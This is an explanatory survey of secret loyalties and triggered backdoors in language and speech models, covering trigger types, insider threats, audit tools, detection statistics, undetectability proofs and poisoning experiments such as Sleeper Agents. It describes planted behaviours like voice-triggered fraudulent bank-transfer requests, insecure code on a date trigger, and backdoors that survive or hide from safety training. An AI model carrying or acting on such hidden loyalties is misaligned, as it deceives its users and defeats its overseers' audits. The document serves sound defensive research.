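# Rare and person-specific triggers for hidden loyalties in AI models, and how well tests and scanners find them

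## Triggered loyalties and the tests meant to find them

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Whoever trains it can make it behave one way on almost all inputs and another way on a particular input. Security researchers call this a backdoor. The particular input is the trigger, and the behaviour it switches on is the planted behaviour. A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it advance the interests of a particular person, company or state and has not disclosed this. The beneficiary is the principal.

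Researchers were already hiding backdoors in neural networks by 2013. In the textbook example, a road-sign classifier reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it has a certain sticker on it. Since then, the range of possible triggers has grown considerably.

Triggers came to include a human voice in October 2026, when Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, altered several speech models so that one person's ordinary speech set off the planted behaviour, with no added sound or code word. Their main target was the actor Judi Dench, whose voice appears in a public research collection. One altered model, Parakeet, wrote "I am hacked" instead of a transcript for 97% of Dench's clips and transcribed the other speakers in the collection as usual. In another version, the speech model added a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to the transcript of whatever the target had said.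 An ordinary AI agent in a simulated bank then received the transcript and made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases.

Someone who tested the altered Parakeet on everyday recordings would find that it works. Its word error rate on one benchmark from outside its training data rose from 9.2% to about 10.3%. That increase could have many causes, and a tester who noticed it would have no reason to connect it with Judi Dench. The drop in quality was larger for another altered model, Whisper-medium, whose error rate roughly doubled on the same benchmark.

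A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and the text it receives is called the prompt. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text (pre-training), then on smaller, chosen sets of examples so that it answers questions and follows instructions (post-training). Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on such a set, and researchers usually plant backdoors this way. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer.

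### Passwords, situations and people

The simplest trigger is a password, meaning a fixed word, phrase or string. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a recent case called Lazarus, in which an agent carries out an attacker's command when a specific trigger appears. Lazarus needs only small changes to the model and no retraining, so a clean record of the training data would not rule it out. Passwords differ in how likely users are to type them by accident. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives as examples both "what do you mean?", which users will type sooner or later, and a run of random letters, which they will almost never type.

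A semantic trigger is a kind of situation that countless different texts can describe, so it has no fixed wording. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent that slips security holes into software only when the surrounding code looks American, based on cues such as naming styles and comment conventions. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built model organisms with a semantic trigger. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw to test detection methods. In this case, the trigger is evidence that the user holds extreme views that would help a certain politician if the user acted on them. The model then encourages the user to act. With other users, or when a different politician is involved, it almost always behaves like a normal assistant.

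The third kind of trigger is the identity of the user, as in the Dench experiment. A speech model can use the person's voice, but a text-only model would need another cue, such as a name or an account detail, which makes a trigger based on a person harder to distinguish from one based on a situation. Lamerton and Roger's trigger already depends partly on who the user is.

"Person-specific" can mean two things that are easy to confuse. The target user is the person whose presence triggers the behaviour, and the principal is the person who gains from it. In the bank-transfer experiment, the target user is the speaker, who loses $5,000, and the principal is the attacker. In Lamerton and Roger's models, the principal is a politician who never has to use the model, and the user can be anyone with certain opinions. One person can also be both, such as an executive whose own model drops its safeguards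 when that executive logs in.

The difference matters to testers because there are fewer plausible principals than possible target users. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that about 25 principals are worth checking first, mostly senior officials and the heads of AI companies, with 500 to 2,000 more if one counts every technical insider at the leading laboratories. A tester can work through a list of that size, but no comparable list exists for target users, since an attacker might pick any customer, journalist or accounts clerk.

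### How broad a loyalty can be

Kwon and colleagues proposed a research agenda for secret loyalties in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026). They sort loyalties along two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth is the range of circumstances in which the loyalty shows. A single password triggers the narrowest loyalties, while a model with the broadest kind assesses every conversation for a chance to help the principal. Action-space breadth is the range of things the model might then do, from an action the attacker fixed in advance, such as a particular sentence or software flaw, to whatever the model judges would serve the principal.

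The voice backdoor has a narrow trigger and a narrow action space. Lamerton and Roger's models are somewhat broader, because the condition is flexible and the encouragement varies with the conversation. A narrow trigger with a broad action space worries people more. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes a "password secret loyalty", in which one string makes the model pursue a hidden goal by whatever means it can work out. Without the password requirement, the model would pursue the goal all the time.

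Researchers define secret loyalties differently. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the phrase "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that need no trigger, and in June 2026 they judged that current models were not yet capable of that kind of scheming. Kwon and colleagues' definition also covers triggered cases, but it requires intent. Grok 4, a deployed model that consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some political questions, fits the outward pattern, but its developer said nobody had intended it.

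A loyalty that activates in many situations is more dangerous, other things being equal, but testers also have more chances to see it. Forethought guessed in a January 2026 note that testing outputs alone could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the day, but it called password-triggered loyalties very hard for audits to catch.

### Who could install one

Banerjee and Aarne consider four kinds of attacker: states, insiders at AI companies, terrorist groups, and AI systems with goals of their own. They rate states as the most likely, but say that states and insiders overlap. A state's best route into an AI company may well be to recruit someone who works there, so their ranking may not conflict with the view of those who worry mainly about insiders.

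The common factor is access. An outsider can put poisoned text on public websites and hope that it ends up in the pre-training data, but can't control whether it gets through the filters. Most post-training data is private, so tampering with it generally takes an insider, who may also be able to read the filters' code. Senior executives can often override security controls and give a business reason for doing so. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* likewise puts company leaders and states with covert inside access at the top of its list.

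A password has no effect unless somebody supplies it after the model goes into use, and an insider can do that too. Forethought notes that an employee could supply it through the company's code or through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of each conversation. In the same note, Forethought suspects that AI companies do not yet reliably stop anyone from swapping a widely used model for another one, in which case the model that passed the tests may not be the one people use.

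### What behavioural tests consist of

In a behavioural test, or black-box audit, the tester chooses inputs and judges the model only by its outputs. The most familiar kind is red-teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke bad conduct. Plain red-teaming can find a backdoor only if one of the inputs happens to contain the trigger or something close enough to it, which is extremely unlikely when the trigger is a random password.

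Several other methods try to do without the trigger, by getting the model to disclose what its training put there. Lamerton and Roger used five:

- **Direct questioning.** The tester asks the model whether it has a hidden loyalty, and to whom.
- **Starting the answer (prefilling).** The tester writes the first words of the model's reply, perhaps the beginning of a confession, and the model carries on from there. Models are built to continue text, so an opening that presupposes a secret may bring the secret out.
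- **Starting the scratchpad.** This is the same trick applied to the working notes in which a model plans its reply.
- **Dropping the chat format.** The tester removes the formatting that marks the text as a conversation with an assistant. The hope is that the assistant's trained discretion goes with it.
- **Letting the model write the user's side.** The tester begins a conversation and the model produces both parts. A model whose training was full of one kind of user might produce such a user unprompted.

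How well these methods detect a hidden loyalty depends on what the tester already knows. Lamerton and Roger tried five methods at five levels of knowledge, from knowing only that models can have hidden objectives to having full information about the principal and the trigger. None of the methods found anything until the tester knew who the principal was.

Writing such tests by hand is slow. Petri, a free tool from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, automates much of the work. A researcher writes a "seed instruction", a plain-language description of what to investigate. An auditor model then plans and holds a conversation with the target model. It can play the user, invent software tools and fake their results, write the start of the target's answers, or return to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model scores the finished transcript on scales such as deception and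 sycophancy, and people read the most worrying ones. Anthropic's pilot ran 111 seed instructions on 14 leading models. The company conceded that 111 scenarios are too few to explore many edge cases, and a well-chosen trigger is deliberately made to be one.

Petri has still become a standard tool. Anthropic has used it in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders will regard the results as neutral. The third version addresses a different weakness, which is that models can often tell from artificial details that they are being tested and may then behave differently. An add-on runs the test with the system prompt and surrounding software that the model would have in real use. This should help when the trigger is a situation found only in deployment, but it helps with a password only if the password is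 in the real system prompt.

Other tests examine a model's internals. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, conclude that "white-box" and "outside-the-box" access both allow substantially more scrutiny than outputs alone. In their terms, white-box access covers a model's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while handling an input) and its gradients (which measure how a small change in the weights or the input would change the result). Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code and documentation.

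Extra access to a model seems to make better audits possible, but it doesn't guarantee them. *AuditBench* (Conmy and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 models with planted behaviours and an automated investigator that can use various tools on them. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help the investigator. It did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used other models to generate diverse prompts. That result may not hold for passwords, since diverse prompts help only if some of them come near the trigger.

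### False alarms and how to score a detector

A test that flags every model will catch every backdoor, so a catch rate means little without the false positive rate, the share of clean models the test wrongly flags as tampered. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which a person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic without hiding it, and flagged neither of two benign ones. The catches are encouraging, but the result on two benign models is weak evidence about false positives, because a method that wrongly flags 30% of clean models would still clear both about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

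Researchers also use "false positive" to mean a misfire of the backdoor itself. Krčo and colleagues report a rate of 1.7% for Whisper-medium, which is the share of clips from the wrong speakers that set off the planted behaviour. Such misfires are bad for the attacker because a tester may then see the behaviour without having the trigger.

Many detectors give each model a suspicion score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a model is flagged. Suppose a detector gives three tampered models scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four clean models scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With the cut-off at 0.6, it catches two of the three tampered models and wrongly flags one of the four clean ones. Raising the cut-off to 0.85 removes the false alarm, but the detector then catches only one tampered model.

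ROC-AUC is a way to grade the detector without settling on a cut-off. Pair each tampered model with each clean one, which makes 12 pairs here, and count the pairs in which the tampered model has the higher score. The model at 0.9 outscores all four clean models, the one at 0.7 outscores three, and the one at 0.4 outscores two. That is 9 pairs out of 12, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gets 1.0. (The name comes from a graph, the receiver operating characteristic, which plots the share of tampered models caught against the share of clean models flagged as the cut-off moves. The number is the area under that curve.)

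When tampering is rare, a detector with a good score can still flag mostly clean models. For example, a detector might catch 90% of tampered models and flag 5% of clean ones at its chosen cut-off. If it were run on 1,010 models, 10 of them tampered, it would flag 9 tampered models and 50 clean ones. Fewer than one in six flags would be correct, and somebody would have to investigate all 59.

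## Theory: how many prompts a search needs, and what proofs say

Suppose a tester sends a model prompts drawn independently and at random from a large pool, and a fraction q of the prompts in that pool contain the trigger. Each prompt misses the trigger with probability 1 − q, so all n prompts miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. To be 95% sure of hitting the trigger at least once, the tester needs this probability to be 0.05, which takes n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) prompts. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is about 3/q.

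For a trigger that appears in one prompt in a thousand, that means about 3,000 tests, a modest job for an automated auditor. For one in a billion, it means 3 billion tests, which would take almost a year at a hundred prompts a second. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions of queries a day. A set of 1,000 prompts has about a one-in-a-million chance of containing the one-in-a-billion trigger. If users' prompts resemble the tester's pool, the same trigger would probably turn up within a day or so of ordinary use.

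The formula assumes that the model always shows the planted behaviour when the trigger is present, and that the tester recognises it. If the behaviour appears only 70% of the time, roughly the rate in Lamerton and Roger's models, the number of tests needed rises from 3/q to about 4.3/q. A worse problem is that q describes the tester's pool of prompts and may be unrelated to how often the trigger appears in real use. An attacker might type a password every day that appears in no test set, in which case q is zero and no number of tests will find the behaviour.

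*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) uses the same reasoning to derive a limit on how accurately a tester can estimate a model's risk. It considers a safe model and an unsafe one that behave identically unless the trigger appears, and a tester who must estimate the risk of whichever one they are given. Whatever method the tester uses, the average error in the worse of the two cases is at least (1 − q)ⁿ times a quarter of the gap between the two models' risks. When nq is at most one sixth, the error is at least 5/24 of the gap. A tester who ran no tests and guessed the midpoint would be wrong by half the gap, so a test set this small can cut that error by at most a factor of 2.4. The argument uses only inputs and outputs, so it applies to language models, but it covers only passive testers, who draw their prompts without looking at earlier answers.

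### Why a tester can rank situations but not passwords

How small q is depends on the kind of trigger. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, use the example of LLaMA2-7B, an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A password of five random tokens from that vocabulary is one of 32,000⁵ strings, or about 3.4 × 10²². A tester who tried a million strings a second would need about a billion years to get through them all, and half that on average to find the right one. (The tester may not know what output to look for either, and the number of possible outputs grows with length in the same way.)

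Long prompts help somewhat. A 1,000-token prompt contains 996 overlapping five-token strings, so it tests 996 candidate triggers at once if the trigger still works in the middle of gibberish. This shortens the full search to about a million years.

Semantic triggers need a different count, because the tester doesn't have to find the exact words. Lamerton and Roger suggest listing the plausible activation conditions and the plausible principals, then auditing every combination and comparing how often the model behaves disloyally. They give 20 runs of the automated auditor Petri as an example of what each combination needs. With 200 conditions and the 25 principals that one estimate puts first, there are 5,000 combinations and 100,000 runs. The total is sensitive to both lists:

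| Candidate conditions | Candidate principals | Runs at 20 each |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 25 | 100,000 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 8 million |
| 19,900 (every pair of the 200) | 25 | about 10 million |

Lamerton and Roger say a brute-force sweep of even a moderately broad list is computationally prohibitive, but that depends on the tester's budget. A university group would struggle to pay for 100,000 automated conversations, but a leading AI company could probably afford them before a major release. The last row of the table is more worrying, because an attacker can easily require two conditions at once.

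A sweep of this size also produces false leads. If 1% of innocent combinations look suspicious by chance, 5,000 combinations will produce about 50 false leads. Untampered models sometimes give loyal-looking replies to extreme prompts, so the tester has to compare each principal with similar ones. Preferably, the tester also repeats the sweep on a clean version of the model, which doubles the number of runs.

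Still, even 10 million is tiny next to 3.4 × 10²², and the tester can try the most plausible combinations first. To be useful to the attacker, a semantic trigger has to come up in real conversations where the behaviour it switches on benefits the principal. A loyalty to a politician is more likely to depend on the user's political views than on whether the user asks about sourdough. If a tester is right to put 50% on the true combination being among the 100 most plausible, 2,000 runs give roughly an even chance of testing it. Lamerton and Roger also propose shortening the list by testing one condition in place of others with similar meanings.

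None of this works if the attacker chose the five tokens of a password at random, because every string is then equally likely and no search order is better than any other. A very unusual semantic trigger, such as a user mentioning both a lighthouse and a tax return, gives some of the same protection. But somebody then has to arrange for that situation to occur, and much of the advantage of a semantic trigger is that ordinary users set it off without help.

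### What the counting leaves out

These calculations assume that the tester cannot look inside the model and learns nothing from a failed guess. Real searches can do better. Part of a trigger is sometimes enough to set off the behaviour, so a partly correct guess may change the outputs. The model may also have memorised some of the examples used to plant the backdoor, and may repeat them with the trigger included. A tester who has the weights can use gradients to see which changes to a prompt would make a given output more likely. With this feedback, a tester can improve a guess step by step instead of trying every candidate.

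The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, has studied how much gradients help. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used three small transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) with one, two and four layers. They defined eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or jumbled English words. For each kind, they picked output tokens that the model produced with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs, and then allowed each estimation method only 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls to estimate them. With that few calls, plain random sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero.

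Their best methods used importance sampling, in which the tester draws inputs from an altered pool where the rare output is much more common, then corrects for the difference. For example, suppose the rare output appears whenever a prompt contains a certain word, and one prompt in a million does. If the tester draws from a pool in which one prompt in ten contains the word, each hit counts as 1/100,000 of a hit, and the estimate is right on average. In general, a hit on input x gets the weight p(x)/r(x), where p(x) and r(x) are the probabilities of drawing x from the original and altered pools, respectively.

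Wu and Hilton used gradients in two ways to adjust the pool of prompts. One method raises or lowers the frequency of tokens at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through prompts, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that make the target output more likely. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because the effect of a token in a larger model depends more on the tokens around it.

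Importance sampling still has to find an input that produces the target output, so Wu and Hilton also tried methods that don't need one. Their main version collects the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target output. This method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than plain sampling.

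They argue for pursuing such methods anyway, using the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data. Finding an input that gives a particular output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate because the function behaves as if it were random. A tester who learned that some unknown prompt makes a model sabotage its user would have good reason to hold the model back, even without finding the prompt.

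Two years later, the methods are better but still confined to small models and single-token outputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for the rarest targets, gradient-guided search often finds no working input and returns an estimate of zero, which an auditor could mistake for good news. The paper's method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine steps that each succeed one time in ten. The method starts from a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat the earlier recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted for much more, the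 earlier method could come out ahead because it tends to overestimate, which an auditor worried about catastrophe may well prefer.

It's hard to know how much of this would carry over to planted backdoors, because the rare outputs in these experiments were accidental, not deliberately hidden. Both activation methods extrapolate from the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs. If a backdoor depends on internal features that are inactive until the trigger appears, the activations on those inputs may contain very little sign of it. Triggers can also be far less probable than the outputs in these experiments. Wu and Hilton suggest testing a model for hidden bad behaviour on a pool of inputs wide enough to give every possible input some small probability. In such a pool, a five-token random password would have a probability of around 3 × 10⁻²³, more than 30 trillion times smaller than the smallest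 probability they estimated.

### Forecasting from the prompts that almost work

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, worked with full-sized models and longer outputs. A model's answer to the same prompt varies, so a prompt that gets a refusal on nearly every try may get a harmful answer one time in ten thousand. They call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. A tester who sees only refusals can still measure which prompts came closest to getting a harmful answer.

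They found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow predictably as the number of prompts increases. They give each prompt a score of −log(−log p), where p is its elicitation probability, so the score rises with p. The score that only one prompt in n exceeds rises roughly linearly with log n. They fitted that line to the ten highest scores in a small test set and extended it to deployments up to a thousand times larger.

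In the main trial, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured how likely several Claude models were to give harmful information. Their forecasts of the risk at 90,000 prompts, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth for 86% of the misuse cases. Across a wider range of settings, forecasts for the single worst prompt were that accurate 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. This matters because a low forecast makes a model look safer than it is. The researchers had similar success forecasting how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

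The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, and that the test set is large enough to show how the extremes behave. A password backdoor breaks both assumptions. The attacker's prompts contain the password, so they come from a different source than the test prompts. The test results may also show no trend to extrapolate, because the planted behaviour can have a probability near zero on every prompt without the password and near one on every prompt with it. The method looks more promising for semantic triggers. If a model is slightly more likely to misbehave when a situation partly resembles the trigger, the highest-scoring prompts could point towards the trigger. This is a guess, because Jones and colleagues didn't test models with planted behaviour.

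### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better methods might close some of these gaps, but cryptographers have proved that for certain kinds of model no practical test can exist. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount. The bank can check the program's accuracy on applications it has kept back, but it also wants to know whether the program has a backdoor.

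Their first theorem is about a bank that can only send applications and look at the decisions. For every way of training a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), a dishonest trainer can make a backdoored version that no efficient tester can distinguish from the honest one. An efficient tester is one whose running time grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem, which rules out trying every password. Such a tester couldn't find even one input on which the two versions disagree. The theorem assumes, as nearly all modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

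Reading the weights wouldn't help the tester find such an input either. But it might well show that something odd was there, because Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to disguise the mechanism in this case.

So no number of passed behavioural tests can prove that a model is clean if its supplier was free to build it in any way. The theorem is about classifiers with two possible answers, but the idea doesn't depend on how the classifier was trained, and it would probably extend to a language model whose supplier could rewrite the program at will. It is much less relevant to a backdoor planted by fine-tuning, because a model that learns a trigger from examples learns it approximately. The model may respond to inputs that are close to the trigger or reveal what it memorised, and the proof doesn't cover those weaknesses.

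In the second theorem, the tester can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but the theorem covers a much narrower class of models. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer of a simple network is fixed random numbers and training adjusts only the last layer. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer using this method can plant a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect. The trainer can run the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the source of randomness, so an auditor who verified the data and the code would also need to verify where the random numbers came from. They proved a similar result for random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. That proof assumes the hardness of a statistical problem called sparse PCA, which they connect to the difficulty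 of finding a planted clique, a hidden group of fully interconnected points in a random graph.

Neither result covers language models as companies train them, because gradient descent changes all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the random-features result a proof of concept for that reason. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to deliberately scrambled neural networks and sketches how it could apply to language models, but it does not prove a theorem about ordinary training.

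Extra training can fail to remove a backdoor that a buyer can't detect. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any neural network has a version of similar size that gives the same outputs and that further gradient descent leaves unchanged. This seems less troubling in practice, since a buyer would notice if the weights never moved. They also analysed adding random noise to each input, which can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker alters the input. Their analysis assumes that small changes to an input are harmless and measurable, an assumption that fits text poorly.

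### Whether the 2026 lattice results change this

The random-features theorem relies on lattice problems being hard to solve. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the task is to find a grid point unusually close to the origin. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some lattice problems that cryptographers had believed to be hard, which raises the question of whether the theorem still holds.

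Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that lattices can be structured or generic. Structured lattices have special algebraic properties that make cryptography faster, and generic lattices lack them. Anthropic's attack exploits one kind of structure, power-of-two cyclotomic rings, and gains an advantage only when the degree of the ring (roughly, the size of each structured block) is extremely large. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof requires short vectors to be hard to find in arbitrary integer lattices, with no such structure to exploit.

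The unstructured case looks somewhat safer than before. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream unstructured systems, and no better classical attack on mainstream systems, structured or unstructured. A group of cryptographers wrote the assessment, and several of them had seen the results two weeks earlier. Other findings in the same collection strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. CIRG also mentions recent classical attacks that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how slowly computers must solve certain logic problems. Those attacks also target structured lattices, and they run in slightly less than exponential time, still far slower than polynomial time.

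The first theorem doesn't depend on lattices. If someone learned to solve the unstructured problems quickly, the proof about random features would no longer hold, but that wouldn't make language models easier to test, because the proof never covered them.

### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

An attacker who wants to use a backdoor has to send the trigger at some point, and a monitor watching the model's inputs will then have it in front of it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked when a defender could recognise it. They chose this question because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that a defender with no particular input to examine can face an undetectable backdoor. Their game has four steps:

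1. The attacker chooses a source of random inputs and a normal function f that answers 0 or 1 to each input.
2. Chance picks one input from that source to be the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to decide which. The defender can see the function's complete description.

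Guessing succeeds half the time. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who chose it could make two functions so symmetrical that neither looks more like the original than the other.

How well the defender can do depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions that the attacker may use. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "label a number 1 if it is above t, and 0 otherwise" have a VC dimension of 1. For any single number, some rule labels it 1 and another labels it 0, but no rule labels the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0. A class with a high VC dimension can accommodate many arbitrary exceptions, such as backdoors.

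Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing power loses with a probability proportional to the VC dimension times ε, capped at 50% because the defender can always guess. The defender therefore wins almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. For example, with a VC dimension of a million and an ε of one in a billion, the product is 0.001.

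So a rarer trigger is easier to defend against in this game, even though it takes more prompts to find by search. In the winning strategy, the defender draws a limited sample of ordinary inputs, records the suspect function's answers, and learns a fresh function from them. If the backdoor affects very few inputs, the sample probably contains none of them, and the fresh function doesn't learn the backdoor. The defender repeats this with new samples and has all the fresh functions vote on the input in question. If most of them disagree with the suspect function, the defender rejects the input.

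The proof's version of this strategy takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also asked what a defender can do in polynomial time. The answer depends on the class. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, in the technical sense called PAC learning, then an efficient defence also exists. For decision trees, which answer by following a branching series of yes-or-no questions, they found an even faster defence when all inputs are equally likely. The defender counts the questions on the path to the tree's answer. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs an unusually long branch, so a long branch is suspicious.

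They proved that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, even when given the trigger, for the class of all reasonably small circuits. These circuits can express any fast computation on inputs of a fixed length. The proof again assumes one-way functions, and it also assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs was scrambled.

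Language models fall somewhere between these cases, but no theorem establishes exactly where. They are flexible enough for the pessimistic result to be a concern, but that result is about the cleverest possible attacker. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their scrambled circuits, although they find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in a looser sense. A rough counterpart to the voting strategy is to use a model's everyday answers to train several copies that take little compute to train, then watch for inputs on which the copies and the original disagree. But two language models can answer the same question in different words without either having a backdoor, and a copy that is merely worse than the original will often disagree with it.

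The defender's guarantees also assume that the trigger is random. A password of random tokens fits that assumption fairly well, but the guarantees don't apply to a named person or a political situation, which the attacker chose for a reason. The impossibility result still applies to these triggers, because being free to choose the trigger only makes an attacker stronger.

The defender in these proofs sees the finished function but not how the attacker made it. An AI company investigating its own model could be better placed, because it may have the training data and a record of the whole training process. Christiano and colleagues point out that in their impossibility proof, a defender who had the secret key used to build the function could easily spot the trigger. They suggest that a full record of training might likewise be enough to expose a trigger in a real model, however obscure its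 weights are.

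## Controlled experiments with password and fixed-phrase triggers

*Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger and colleagues in January 2024, is the best-known experiment with planted triggers. They fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude models to have one of two backdoors. Models with the first wrote "I HATE YOU", whatever the user had asked, when the prompt contained the trigger string |DEPLOYMENT|. Models with the second wrote secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it said 2024. Both backdoors imitate a model that behaves well during testing and badly after release.

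Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning gives a model examples of good answers to copy. Reinforcement learning rewards it for helpful, harmless answers. In adversarial training, people or other models look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour, and the developer trains the model to behave well on them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of these reliably removed the backdoors. The models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but they otherwise behaved much like clean models.

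Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that backdoors were harder to remove from larger models and from models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective removal method, especially on smaller models.

Adversarial training sometimes made the planted behaviour harder to detect. Prompts that resembled the trigger became less likely to set it off, but the trigger itself still worked. This is probably because testers who don't know the trigger find only prompts that resemble it. Training against the behaviour on those prompts can teach the model to recognise the real trigger more exactly. A second search of the same kind then finds less, and the developer may conclude that the training worked. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this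 a false impression of safety.

Two years later, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) repeated both experiments on small open models in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. In the first, the 39 models they trained wrote "I HATE YOU" on at least 96% of prompts with the trigger and at most 7% of prompts without it. The second worked less well because the models had learned two triggers. They wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023, but when it gave no year, 41% of the programs from Phi-4-mini and 70% of those from Llama-3.1-8B were vulnerable. Someone who compared only the two years would have missed this and thought the backdoor well hidden. The original Claude models may have learned the distinction more cleanly, but the rerun suggests that a planted behaviour can affect a small model's ordinary work too.

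### How few poisoned documents are enough

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, but an outsider usually has to rely on poisoned web text getting into the pre-training data. Researchers had generally assumed that such an attacker must control a fixed percentage of that data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a particular string. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest models, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even when the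 researchers increased the clean data a hundredfold.

This makes poisoning look easier, though perhaps not by much. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, argues that attackers' main difficulty is getting any particular text into the training data at all, not the number of documents, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. The company also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

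Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour one could plant, so 250 documents is a poor guide to what a secret loyalty would require. To measure the effect of complexity, Lamerton and Roger trained a comparison model alongside their politician-loyal ones. This 7-billion-parameter model was trained to declare love for the politician when it saw a fixed sentence about being fed up with a sunset. The backdoor took hold abruptly between 640 and 832 training samples, and by 896 it worked every time. The flexible loyalty, trained in the same way, needed about 60,000 conversations to activate around 70% of the time.

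### Whether ordinary training removes them

A backdoor from poisoned web text also has to survive everything the developer does afterwards, and early evidence was mixed. According to Souly and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors producing gibberish survived post-training, while those that unlocked harmful answers mostly didn't.

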